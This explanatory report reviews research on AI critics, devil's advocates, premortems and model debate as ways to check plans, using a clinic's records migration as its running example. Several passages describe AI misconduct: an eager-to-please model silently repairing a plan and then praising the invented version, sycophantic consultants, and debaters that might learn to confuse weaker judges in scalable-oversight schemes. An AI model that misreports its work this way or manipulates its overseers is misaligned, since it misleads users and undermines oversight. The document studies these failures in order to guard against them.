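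Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that their critic was the same model as the actor, read the same history and could not check the current state. It therefore lacked both the context independence and the model independence described in the previous section, and had no extra information to compensate. The test also used only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. The researchers chose these models because they do not reason at length before answering, and newer models that do may recognise many more impossible tasks. However, in older work that the researchers cite, o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised only 27% of impossible Blocksworld puzzles.

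The user can help by asking separately whether the plan is feasible. A model asked "Is there any way to import 60,000 records between Sunday morning and Sunday midnight?" can simply answer no, whereas a model asked for an improved schedule is likely to produce another schedule.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A critic also has to avoid drowning the real faults in false ones. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, of which 2 are faulty and 18 are sound. The critic has a recall of 60% and wrongly objects to 20% of the sound steps. On average it reports 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 real faults and 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 false ones, so only 1.2 of its 4.8 complaints are real. With F faulty steps, S sound steps, recall r and false-alarm rate a, the general formula is:

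precision = rF / (rF + aS)

Here, only 25% of the critic's complaints are real, although it judges most sound steps and most faulty steps correctly. Sound steps outnumber faulty ones by nine to one, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false complaints than real ones. For half of its complaints to be real, the critic would have to object to fewer than 7% of the sound steps while still catching the same share of faulty ones.

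If the manager adds a second critic of the same quality, with independent errors, and reads every complaint from either, recall rises to 1 − 0.4² = 84%, but the share of sound steps that draw an objection also rises, to 1 − 0.8² = 36%. Reading only the complaints that both critics make removes most of the false alarms but also misses many of the real faults.

| Arrangement | Real faults reported | False alarms | Share of complaints that are real |
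|---|---|---|---|
| One critic | 1.2 | 3.6 | 25% |
| Two critics, all complaints | 1.7 | 6.5 | 21% |
| Two critics, shared complaints only | 0.7 | 0.7 | 50% |

Actual critics are not fully independent. Song's results implied an error correlation of about 0.31 between Claude and GPT-5.4. At that correlation, the pair's recall would be roughly 77% instead of 84%.

A critic with low precision can still be worth using. If each complaint takes five minutes to check, the manager spends 24 minutes on the single critic's complaints and finds 1.2 real faults. Adding the second critic takes another 17 minutes and finds about half a fault more. That extra time is well spent if the fault would leave the clinic without an appointment system, but not if little depends on the plan.

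When the critic reviews the plan again, a smaller share of its complaints are real. Suppose the manager fixes the 1.2 real faults from the first round, which leaves 0.8 among the 20 steps, and the critic reviews the plan again with the same rates. It reports about 0.5 real faults and 3.8 false ones, so only 11% of its complaints are real. Even that figure is optimistic, because the critic has already missed the remaining faults once. If the critic is told to continue until it finds nothing, it may therefore object to sound steps for several rounds. A fixed limit of two or three rounds is probably better.

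### Putting a critic on the reviewer

A second critic could test the complaints, as an alternative to pooling them. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) applies this approach to computer code. One model writes the code, a second reviews it, and a third, the critic, can challenge the review. The reviewer then answers. The code stays unchanged during this exchange, which can last up to five rounds. Afterward, the first model revises the code using the review that the other two have agreed on. Qiu and Gill write that the method could also handle plans, but their experiments are on code.

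With no review, the model solved 77% of 105 programming problems. It did no better when it reviewed its own code or had a single reviewer, and it solved 75% when it pooled comments from two independent reviewers. With three reviewers and a coordinator, it reached 82% according to the paper's table, although the text gives 85% in one place. With Adversarial Review, it reached 87%. Each percentage point is about one problem, so the small differences mean little, but Adversarial Review's ten-point gain over no review is more substantial.

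When Qiu and Gill measured the quality of the reviews, the method at first came last. They had it review 100 real software changes and compared its comments with those of the human reviewers. Its F1 was 0.457, against 0.495 for a single reviewer. In one case, the reviewer listed a real bug along with two or three vague worries, and the critic accepted them all and added a speculation of its own. In another, the critic raised a real bug that the reviewer had missed, but withdrew the objection after the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code.

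Qiu and Gill then changed only the instructions. A critic that disagreed with the reviewer's complaint had to either cite code that contradicted it or mark the objection as unproven. In the second case, the reviewer had to find code that settled the question, and drop the complaint if the code refuted it. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the arrangements they compared. They measured this gain on the same 100 code changes in which they had found the problem, so it may be smaller on new ones. The scoring also counts any comment the human reviewers did not make as wrong, even if it describes a real bug.

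The same rule would work for part of the clinic's plan. A critic that objects to the import can cite the two figures, and a reviewer can dismiss the objection only by showing that the import would run faster. If the critic objects that there is no way back after Friday, it can cite only the date the contract ends. A strict demand for evidence could remove objections like this one, which depend on judgement, so the manager might have the critic list its unproven objections separately.

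Arrangements like this are easy to add to existing coding tools. Qiu and Gill describe Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot as having a main agent that calls subagents, separate runs that each do one narrow job. In one experiment, they gave Claude Code the whole procedure as a page of written instructions. All the roles in the programming and review tests used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gains there did not require different models.

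### Reviewers with different information

The critic and the reviewer in Adversarial Review read the same code, but the writing system in *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) deliberately gives its reviewers different material. One agent drafts a document. A second, the Corroborator, has the source material and checks whether it supports each claim. A third, the Critic, sees only the draft and the assignment, and judges whether the argument is clear and complete. The software blocks the Critic's access to the sources, so it cannot open them even if the draft persuades it to try.

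The reasoning is that anyone who knows the sources, including the planner, fills gaps in a draft without noticing them. A reviewer who has read the clinic's contract, the supplier's emails and the whole planning conversation could check every date, but might not notice that the plan doesn't cover what happens if the import fails. A reviewer who has only the plan would have to ask about that.

Over 474 writing tasks, the Corroborator classified 52% of the drafts it reviewed as containing fabrication, though some of those objections may have been false alarms. Quality scores rose by 79% on average between the first draft and the accepted one, but a rise is almost guaranteed when a system keeps revising until a draft is good enough. When Waites gave the system an assignment that it could complete only by making things up, it first tried to fabricate, then moved over five rounds to refusing and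 suggesting alternatives. The clinic's manager would want that response to an impossible import, but this is a single case.

Waites presents these as observations of a working system, not as a controlled experiment. He did not compare the Critic with one that could read the sources, so the results cannot show that hiding the sources helped. All the agents used models from one family, Claude 4.5, and the system itself drafted the paper, with Waites directing and correcting it.

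Another way to keep reviewers from duplicating each other is to give them different questions. In *IACDM*, Moreira (2026) has a model attack a software design through up to 19 "lenses", each with its own criteria, before anyone writes code. In a test on 12 projects, every lens found at least one defect that no other lens found, and the average overlap was 11%. Low overlap could mean that the lenses reveal different real faults, or that the model invents different faults under each lens. Moreira claims only that the lenses are not redundant. Every project used the method, so the test cannot show whether it leads to better software.

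Moreira also noticed that the method produced commitments, such as an agreed fix for a serious fault, but had no later step for comparing them with the finished system. The same could happen at the clinic. The manager might agree to ask the old supplier for another week of access, and the critic might then drop its objection, without anyone checking by Friday evening whether the supplier said yes.

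## Devil's advocates, red teams and premortems

A critic may read the clinic's plan and report that it found nothing wrong. Three methods that people used long before AI rule out that answer by having the reviewer start from a pessimistic assumption. A devil's advocate assumes the proposal is wrong and argues against it. A red team assumes an opponent or a hostile environment will attack the plan, and looks for where the attack would succeed. In a premortem, reviewers assume the plan has already failed and try to explain why.

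| Method | Question for the clinic's plan | What it might bring up |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | Why should the clinic not do this? | The clinic is paying overtime to give up a working system before anyone has used the new one. |
| Red team | If you wanted this move to fail, what would you do? | Email staff a fake login page on Saturday, when they are expecting new passwords. |
| Premortem | It is Wednesday and the move has failed. What happened? | Patients missed their appointments because nobody sent reminders. |

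The questions overlap, and a good devil's advocate might also think of the reminders, but each question makes some faults easier to find. A devil's advocate can attack the goal, while reviewers using the other two methods more naturally accept it and look for ways the clinic might miss it. The red team introduces people who cause trouble on purpose, who are absent from the clinic's plan. In the premortem, the reviewer has to describe what happens after Monday, when missing reminders would start to matter.

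These methods all differ from authentic dissent, which is disagreement from someone who actually holds the opposing view. A receptionist who tells the manager that the move is a mistake may be wrong, but she believes it and probably has a reason that comes from her own work. A colleague playing devil's advocate at the same meeting may privately think the plan is fine.

### Devil's advocacy, consensus and the counter-plan

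Early experiments compared devil's advocacy with the way companies usually made large decisions. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* calls the usual method the expert approach, in which managers decide on the basis of analyses and proposals from staff experts. A manager who accepts an AI assistant's plan is doing much the same.

The experiments also tested a fourth method, dialectical inquiry, in which someone draws up a rival plan from contrary assumptions and the group debates the two plans. Cosier thought the fundamental difference from devil's advocacy was that dialectical inquiry requires a specific alternative, and that devil's advocacy might bring the same benefits without one. For the clinic, the rival plan could be to close on Monday and Tuesday and import the records while the old system is still running. Comparing the two plans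 would show the manager that the original assumes a closed day is worse than a risk to the records. A devil's advocate could also attack that assumption, but would not have to propose a better plan.

Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research as showing that devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry both improve on the expert approach. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared the two techniques with consensus, in which a group talks until it agrees. Both led to better recommendations than consensus and brought out better assumptions, and dialectical inquiry did best on the assumptions. But the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their decision and keep working together.

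To find out where the advantage came from, Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making*, compared each group's work with the average of what its members could do alone. Groups using either conflict method produced significantly better recommendations and assumptions than their average member, and consensus groups did not. This test is fairly easy to pass, since a group could do so by adopting its ablest member's plan. Even so, argument seems to have helped groups use what their members already knew.

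Structured disagreement does not always make participants less satisfied. In *The Boundaries Extended* (1991), business students and experienced managers ran companies in a business game. Dialectical inquiry put their companies in a better long-term position than devil's advocacy or consensus did, and participants also liked it best.

The clinic's manager may be working alone, so a result about individuals is more relevant than one about groups. De Dreu and Weingart (2003) report that, in Schwenk's 1990 review, individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than those who were not. But people in such experiments usually work on a company from a case study or a game. They have not spent weeks on the plan, and nobody will blame them if it goes wrong, so they can probably accept an objection more easily than a manager who has already booked the overtime.

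### Assigned and authentic dissent

Devil's advocacy does less well in comparisons with real disagreement. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a person who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed with it, or did not know the advocate's view. The authentic dissenter led to more and better solutions than any of the three advocates.

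The first kind of advocate believed the argument, and the group knew it, yet that person still had less effect than someone who had not been assigned a role. Sincerity alone therefore does not seem to be enough. The group may treat whatever an appointed objector says as part of the exercise. Nemeth and her colleagues describe an earlier study in which a devil's advocate seemed mainly to make people think of further support for the view they already held. A manager who hears a routine objection to the Sunday import might likewise think of reasons why Sunday is long enough.

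Before deciding, groups tend to seek out information that supports the option they already favour. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups, all three members favoured the same option beforehand, and in others one member disagreed. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy. Real disagreement did more than devil's advocacy to prevent a one-sided search for information. Confidence explained an important part of the effect, presumably because people who already agree feel surer of their choice and see less need to look for evidence against it.

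A real dissenter may also know something that the others do not. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues had 135 groups of three choose among four job candidates. They divided the information so that members could identify the best candidate only by combining what they knew. Groups did poorly when all three members arrived preferring the same wrong candidate, and disagreement beforehand improved the decisions. An appointed devil's advocate who has read the same material as everyone else can interpret it differently, but has no new facts to add.

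This limitation applies strongly to an AI reviewer that has only the manager's written plan. It can divide 60,000 by 2,000, but it has no experience of working at the clinic. The receptionist may object because she remembers that reminders disappeared the last time the clinic changed software, and telling the model to disagree would not give it that information.

Devil's advocacy may still help people voice disagreement they already have. *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (2009) concerns escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. Groups of three repeatedly decided how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups that had both real differences of preference and a devil's advocate. At the clinic, escalation could mean paying for more overtime on Sunday afternoon when the import is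 hopelessly late. On this evidence, appointing someone to argue for stopping would help most if at least one person in the room already had doubts.

### The evidence for premortems

*Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes a premortem as a meeting held before a project begins. The leader announces that the project has failed badly. Everyone writes down possible reasons on their own, and then they take turns reading one out until the leader has a full list. People with doubts can voice them without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone to explain a failure. A premortem can therefore bring out authentic dissent, even though the failure is invented.

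The best-known figure in support of premortems is misleading. Klein writes that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes, citing an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989). That experiment measured how many reasons people gave and what kind they were, but not whether they were correct, so it cannot show that premortems make people better at predicting what will go wrong.

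The experiment also separated two parts of a premortem, looking back from the future and treating the outcome as certain. Certainty made most of the difference, with people explaining an event more fully when they took it as definite, whether it was in the past or the future. If the same is true of plans, "This move will certainly fail on Sunday; explain why" might work as well as asking the reviewer to imagine looking back on the failure from next Wednesday. A longer list of reasons is useful if it includes a fault the manager had missed, but it may also include more false alarms.

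Loweimi and colleagues suggest a more detailed premortem prompt for AI. The user asks the model to tell the story of the failure and its early warning signs, then name the most likely failure, the most dangerous one and the biggest hidden assumption, and finally propose a revised direction. Separating the likely failure from the dangerous one would help the clinic. Its most likely failure is an incomplete import, while the most dangerous is having no working appointment system and no way back to the old one. A single ranked list might put a dozen small annoyances above the most dangerous failure.

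The warning signs help the manager know when to act. For example, if fewer than 10,000 records have arrived five hours into the import, the work is already behind schedule. Like the rest of the advice, these prompts are untested.

A model's premortem also cannot bring out the private doubts of staff who are not in the conversation, and bringing out those doubts is what makes Klein's meeting valuable. The manager could run the exercise with the staff first and then ask the model to add to their list. Showing them the model's list first might save time, but they could then spend the meeting discussing its ideas instead of writing down their own.

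### A model that argues against the group

In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a language model as devil's advocate in groups that made decisions with a recommendation from a separate AI system. The model argued against either this recommendation or the group's majority view, and in some versions the members could reply to it.

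Devil's advocates that opposed the AI's recommendation showed some potential to help groups follow it when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. They usually did not make the task feel much harder, and groups had a better opinion of advocates they could talk to. This set-up is close to having a second model criticize the plan that the clinic's assistant wrote, except that a recommendation is a single verdict, while the clinic's plan has many parts that could be wrong separately.

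In later experiments, the model opposed people. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) put 48 people into 12 online groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior". The seniors could decide whether the junior received a bonus of 5,000 won, about a quarter of the full payment, although the researchers ultimately paid everyone the same. The groups chose an employee to promote in one task and a business partner in another. The background information steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a bold one.

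Each group worked on one task without AI and on the other with GPT-4o as a devil's advocate. About every eight messages, the system summarised the leading view, expressed some sympathy for it, and asked a question that challenged it. A separate component checked that the system was not repeating itself.

Participants rated their experience on scales from 1 to 7. With the devil's advocate, average satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55, and satisfaction with the outcome rose from 5.31 to 5.89. Juniors gained the most, with their satisfaction with the outcome rising from 4.08 to 4.96. Psychological safety (how free people feel to disagree without suffering for it) and workload both rose slightly, but neither increase was statistically significant.

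Unlike the consensus experiments of the 1980s, this one found no drop in satisfaction, possibly because no group member had to raise the objections. But neither task had a correct answer, so the researchers could measure only how people felt about their decisions, not whether the objections would prevent a mistake such as starting the clinic's import on Sunday.

The interviews suggest that the objections may not have changed much. One senior said the model had worked as a trigger at first, but that he or she "tended to ignore it" as the discussion went on. A junior thought that if the outcome would be the same either way, it was better to decide without the AI and save the energy. Lee and colleagues concluded that the model helped mainly by making the atmosphere more open, and less through its arguments.

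### A model that speaks for the junior

If an assigned objection has less force than a real one, a model could pass on real ones. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, designed a version in which the junior member could privately message the devil's advocate, and the model would rephrase the message and present it to the group as its own opinion. An anonymous suggestion box would offer little protection in a group of one junior and three seniors who agree, because everybody could guess who wrote the objection. The model also kept producing its own objections so that nobody could tell which ones had come from a person.

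*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested a model that made counterarguments in group discussions, with 96 people in 24 groups. Each group did one task without AI and one with it. In half of the groups, the model made only its own counterarguments. In the other half, it also passed on private messages from the group's junior member, who was the only one who knew about this channel. The researchers expected the channel to make junior members feel safer, but it made them feel less safe.

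| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI makes its own objections | AI also passes on the junior's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Overall satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

Juniors with the private channel typed an average of about 709 characters, compared with 578 without AI, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The seniors' ratings hardly changed. Across the whole experiment, the final decision matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time.

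The interviews suggest what went wrong. One junior had hoped that an opinion would get more recognition if it came from the AI, and felt intimidated when it did not. A senior said of the model, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Juniors probably found it discouraging to have their arguments dismissed because colleagues thought the AI had come up with them. They also had to wait up to eight messages for the model to post, and the discussion might have moved on by then. One complained that the model had made an idea sound too formal.

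The experiment appears to include the same groups as the earlier one, so it does not independently confirm the benefit of counterarguments. In both papers, juniors who faced only the model's own objections have an average safety score of 4.08 and a standard deviation of 2.15. Both papers also quote a junior making almost the same remark about deciding without the AI. The result for the private channel is new, but it rests on 12 juniors, all in Korea, whose opinions came from background information they had received. Someone with years of experience and a job at stake might value the protection more, or resent losing the credit more.

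The result is a reason for the clinic not to feed the receptionist's worry into an AI review and present it as the model's idea. The manager might dismiss it as a routine objection, not knowing that it came from the only person who had seen reminders disappear before. It would probably be better to say that a staff member raised the point, if she agrees, and to let the model help her explain it.

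### Can a model that was told to object count as a dissenter?

An argument can be correct whatever the motives of the person or model making it. A model playing devil's advocate or a worried receptionist could point out that the import takes 30 hours, and the manager could check the sum in either case. For faults that can be checked like this, it makes no difference whether the dissent is authentic.

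But people also learn something from the mere fact that somebody objects, and an assigned role destroys that information. The odds that a plan is sound change after an objection as follows:

odds after the objection = odds before × P(objection | sound plan) / P(objection | flawed plan)

A devil's advocate objects to every plan, so the probability of an objection is 1 whether the plan is sound or flawed, and the objection doesn't change the odds that the plan is sound. The agreeable assistant in the earlier example was a poor reviewer in most respects, but its rare objections cut the chance that a plan was sound from 50% to 20%, while an obedient devil's advocate leaves it at 50%. The same is true of a premortem, because a model that must explain a failure will find an explanation for any plan, however good.

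The model objected about every eight messages, whether or not the group was about to make a mistake, so the group could learn nothing from the timing of its objections. The senior who came to ignore it may have been responding sensibly. A person who objects has usually decided that the plan is worse than most. The juniors in these experiments also believed that disagreeing could cost them money, which gave the seniors some reason to think that an objection was sincere. Passing a junior's objection through the model removed the risk for the junior, but also removed this evidence of sincerity.

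The manager can recover some information by checking the devil's advocate's objections. In an invented example, the devil's advocate reviews 100 sound plans and 100 flawed ones. In 60 of the flawed plans, it names a serious fault that holds up when the manager checks it. In 5 of the sound plans, the manager accepts a fault that is not there.

| What the manager learns | Sound plans | Flawed plans | Chance that the plan is sound |
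|---|---|---|---|
| The model objects | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| At least one serious objection survives checking | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| No serious objection survives checking | 95 | 40 | 70% |

A failed attack is therefore mildly reassuring, but only if the attacker is good at finding faults. If the model named a real fault in only 20 of the flawed plans, a plan would have about a 54% chance of being sound after a failed attack, barely higher than without a review. The table also assumes that the manager can usually tell real faults from false ones.

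To get both kinds of information, the manager can first open a new chat and ask whether the plan is sound, in words that leave the model free to approve it. If the model objects, that is some evidence against the plan, because it could have said yes. After getting this answer, the manager can tell the model to argue against the plan as strongly as it can, and judge the arguments one by one. The first answer is still not authentic dissent in the full human sense, since the model has no stake in the clinic and no experience of working there. But like a colleague's objection, it is informative because it depends on the plan.

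The results from Nemeth and her colleagues are harder to apply to AI models because their listeners were dealing with a person. They found that an assigned role weakened even sincere arguments. Users might discount a model's objections in the same way, or they might discount them less because they never expected the model to be sincere. At least some people seem to discount them heavily, as the seniors who ignored the AI did. A direct test would show people the same objection to a plan, telling some that the model had been free to approve the plan and others that it had been told to object.

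### When the model repairs the plan before judging it

A devil's advocate can waste its effort on trivial weaknesses, such as a typing error in the clinic's schedule. One remedy is steelmanning, which means stating a position in its strongest fair form before criticising it. Loweimi and colleagues recommend doing this before a premortem, because imagining how a weakened version of the plan failed will turn up faults that the real plan does not have. If the reviewer misreads the schedule as putting staff training on Tuesday, it may explain at length how a day without trained staff ruined the move.

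Steelmanning can also go too far. A model may fill the gaps in a weak plan without saying so, then approve an improved version that nobody proposed. Loweimi and colleagues call this the "iron man" error. In their example, a model reviewing a plan to expand a software business invents a hiring schedule and concludes that the staffing risk is under control, when it should have reported that the plan had no hiring schedule.

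The same could easily happen to the clinic. A model asked for the strongest version of the plan might write that staff will "verify the exported data on Friday and keep the old system available as a fallback", though neither step is in the plan. If the model then reports that the data and the fallback are well covered, the manager may read this as praise for the existing plan and let the contract end on Friday without checking anything. This is worse than an ordinary missed fault because the model had to detect the gap to fill it.

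An assistant eager to please would be especially prone to this error, because it can appear critical and still reach an encouraging conclusion about the improved plan. The repair also reads like a summary, so a manager who knows roughly what the plan says may skim over the one clause that changed.

Loweimi and colleagues suggest asking for the strongest version that the plan's own text supports, with every repair listed separately. For the clinic, that list would contain "check the export for reminders" and "keep access to the old system for another week". Each repair corresponds to a fault, so the list would give the manager much of what a critic should have found. The manager can also ask the model to quote the line of the plan that supports each strength it claims. The model could quote the line that schedules the import but would find none about a fallback.

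## Debate between two models with the user as judge

When a devil's advocate attacks the clinic's plan, nobody answers for the plan except the manager. In a debate, a second model defends it, and the manager decides which model is right. (Some researchers also use "debate" for agents that argue until they settle on a joint answer, without a judge.)

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, trace the idea to Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), who wanted a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In the version that Michael and colleagues tested, a debate has five steps:

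1. The judge reads a question with two possible answers and writes down how likely each one seems.
2. Each debater writes an opening statement for its assigned answer without seeing the other's.
3. The judge reads both statements, comments or asks questions, and updates the probabilities.
4. The debaters reply in turn and can now attack each other's claims.
5. The judge either asks for another round or stops and gives a verdict.

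### Why a false claim should lose

Irving and his co-authors argued that debate favours the truth as long as lying is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose the model defending the clinic's plan claims that the import will finish by midnight on Sunday. Its opponent can answer in one line that the import will take 30 hours. To rescue the claim, the defender has to dispute the number of records or the speed of the import, and the opponent can then ask where the new figure comes from. The manager only has to follow the argument, because the opponent has already pointed out the flaw. Models trained to win debates like this should learn not to make claims that an opponent can easily refute.

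This argument applies to models that have been through such training. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) that the theory guarantees accurate supervision only once the training has converged. A manager who opens two chats and assigns each a side is using ordinary assistants that are playing roles without that training.

Refuting a claim can also be harder than making it. An opponent can write in seconds that the new system may not run on the clinic's computers, but the manager may have to call the supplier to rule this out. The opponent can raise any number of such objections, even to a sound plan. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) leaves open the possibility that stronger models will learn to confuse the judge and drag out the debate.

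### Consultancy as a stand-in for one assistant

Researchers measure what the opponent adds by comparing debate with consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer and the judge can question the expert. Consultancy resembles asking one persuasive assistant about something the user cannot easily check. Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of what training on human approval could produce, including sycophancy.

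In standard consultancy, researchers choose the consultant's side at random, so it argues for the wrong answer half the time and often opposes the user. A compliant assistant usually takes the user's side, so it is wrong mainly when the user is wrong. Open consultancy is more realistic because the model chooses which answer to defend, but it still chooses the answer it rates as correct, which may differ from the one the user hopes to hear.

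| Arrangement | Who chooses the side | When the judge hears a case for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | The researchers, at random | Half the time |
| Open consultancy | The model | When the model is mistaken |
| Compliant assistant | In effect, the user | When the user is mistaken |

### Experiments up to 2024

In early trials, reading one or two rounds of debate between people did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues allowed longer debates and recruited most of their debaters from New York University's debate team. Their judges answered difficult questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters had the full story and could show the judge short quotations from it.

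With people arguing, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. With OpenAI's GPT-4 arguing, the figures were 78% and 80%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 often repeated quotations it had already used and seldom responded to its opponent's points. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

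Debate's ten-point lead among people depends heavily on how often the consultant is wrong. Judges were right in 60% of sessions when the human consultant argued for the wrong answer. If half of the consultants argued for the right answer, judges must have been right in about 88% of those consultants' sessions to reach 74% overall. With a consultant who argued for the right answer 90% of the time, they would have been right in about 0.9 × 88% + 0.1 × 60% = 85% of sessions, as often as with debate. In practice, judges might also trust such a consultant more, including when it was wrong. The ten-point lead is therefore a poor guide to how much a user would gain by adding an opponent to an assistant that is usually right.

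In 2024, Khan and colleagues ran a similar hidden-story test with AI debaters and also found that debate beat consultancy. Arnesen and colleagues criticize the comparison because the AI judge agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time. Those consultants were wrong in half of their sessions, so the judge could not have been right in more than 60% of them.

Kenton and colleagues tried a wider range of questions, including mathematics, code and logic. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and models of equal or lower ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues consider consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant is so often wrong. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge could not see the source text, but gave little or no advantage when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

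The clinic's manager can read the whole plan, so a debate about the plan alone resembles the tasks where debate helped little. Debate could be more useful if the answer were in an 80-page supplier contract that nobody at the clinic had read. The manager could give both models the contract and require them to quote the clauses they rely on.

Kenton and colleagues also let a model choose which answer to defend. In open consultancy, the judge believed the consultant as often when it chose the wrong answer as when it chose the right one. In open debate, one debater defended the answer it preferred and the other had to oppose it. Compared with open consultancy, judges did slightly worse when the first debater was right, but were much better at rejecting its answer when it was wrong. An assistant defending its own plan against a second model is in much the same position as the first debater.

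### Whether the debaters need to answer each other

Arnesen and colleagues separated the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of refutation. They trained a small Llama model to argue about the same kind of stories, hidden from the judge, and used a version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge.

| What the judge read | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
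| A case for each answer, side by side, by consultants who never saw each other's arguments | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Seven points of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate appeared without either side answering the other. Judgments were also as accurate after debates with only opening statements as after two-turn debates. Either the models were not really refuting each other, or the judge got little from their refutations.

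Training for debate seemed to improve the arguments. Judge accuracy rose by four points as the debaters improved, and the trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories. Training consultants to be more persuasive did not make the judge more accurate.

This suggests that the clinic manager could replace a debate with something simpler, asking for the strongest case for the plan in one new chat and the strongest case against it in another, then reading them side by side. However, the judge in this experiment was a model that had not written either answer.

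### Judges who already have an opinion

Michael and colleagues' judges mostly began close to 50–50 because they knew nothing about the story, whereas a plan's author already believes in the plan. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested people with existing views. They asked 68 participants, half with mainstream scientific views and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Participants judged each claim before and after a three-round session with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which acted as either two debaters or one consultant.

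Among participants with mainstream views, accuracy rose from 64.2% to 71.1% with debate and fell from 63.4% to 55.9% with consultancy. Sceptical participants became more accurate with both, going from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. For them, the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

In about half of the consultancies, the consultant happened to argue for what the judge already believed. Of the sessions in the debate experiments, these most closely resemble working with an assistant that follows the user. The debate figures below are calculated from the accuracy that Rahman and colleagues report and the share of judges who changed their answer.

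| What the judge heard | Started right and stayed right | Started wrong and ended right |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant who agreed with the judge | 90% | 19% |
| One consultant who disagreed | 49% | 75% |
| A debate | 85% | 45% |

Mistaken judges usually stayed mistaken when the consultant agreed with them. A consultant who disagreed with the judge corrected three-quarters of the mistaken judges, but also talked half of the judges who were right out of their answer. Debate corrected fewer mistakes than a consultant who disagreed, but it led far fewer judges to give up a correct answer.

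The best of these therefore depends on how often people start out right. At these rates, debate gives the highest overall accuracy if about 46% to 84% of users do. Below that range a lone opponent does better, and above it an agreeable adviser does. The clinic's manager is wrong about the import, so a lone opponent would be most likely to correct that belief, but the manager cannot know this when choosing a reviewer.

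Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with low confidence but only 33.3% of those with high confidence. A manager who has already booked the overtime is probably closer to the high-confidence group.

An experiment with a more typical adviser found less benefit from hearing both sides. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people chat with a model and then answer questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an artificial language. They told participants that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its own answer was correct on three out of four. Half of the participants first read a model-written argument for each possible answer.

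Participants who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, and Recchia and colleagues found no significant overall benefit. Always accepting the model's own answer would have scored 75%. Participants who read both arguments were more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. If this result holds up, an argument against the assistant's answer is most useful when the assistant is wrong, but the user cannot know beforehand when that is.

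### A critic that may agree

In most of these experiments, at least one debater had to defend an answer whether or not it was right. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed this requirement. One model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argued for it. A critic was free to agree or disagree, and a weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared this setup with open consultancy, where the judge heard only from the proposer.

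Adding the critic helped in three of the five combinations of models, raising the judge's average F1 across correct and incorrect solutions by 7 to 16 points. The main benefit was that judges approved fewer wrong solutions. On the programming problems, a second consultant arguing without a critic did not produce the same gain, so the benefit did not come just from using more computing power.

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. Neither condition held in the two combinations that did not improve. In one of these, which used OpenAI's gpt-oss models, the judge working without a critic had checked the solution itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. With a critic, this fell to between 16% and 31%, as the judge tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. The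 explanation is tentative because it is based on only five combinations.

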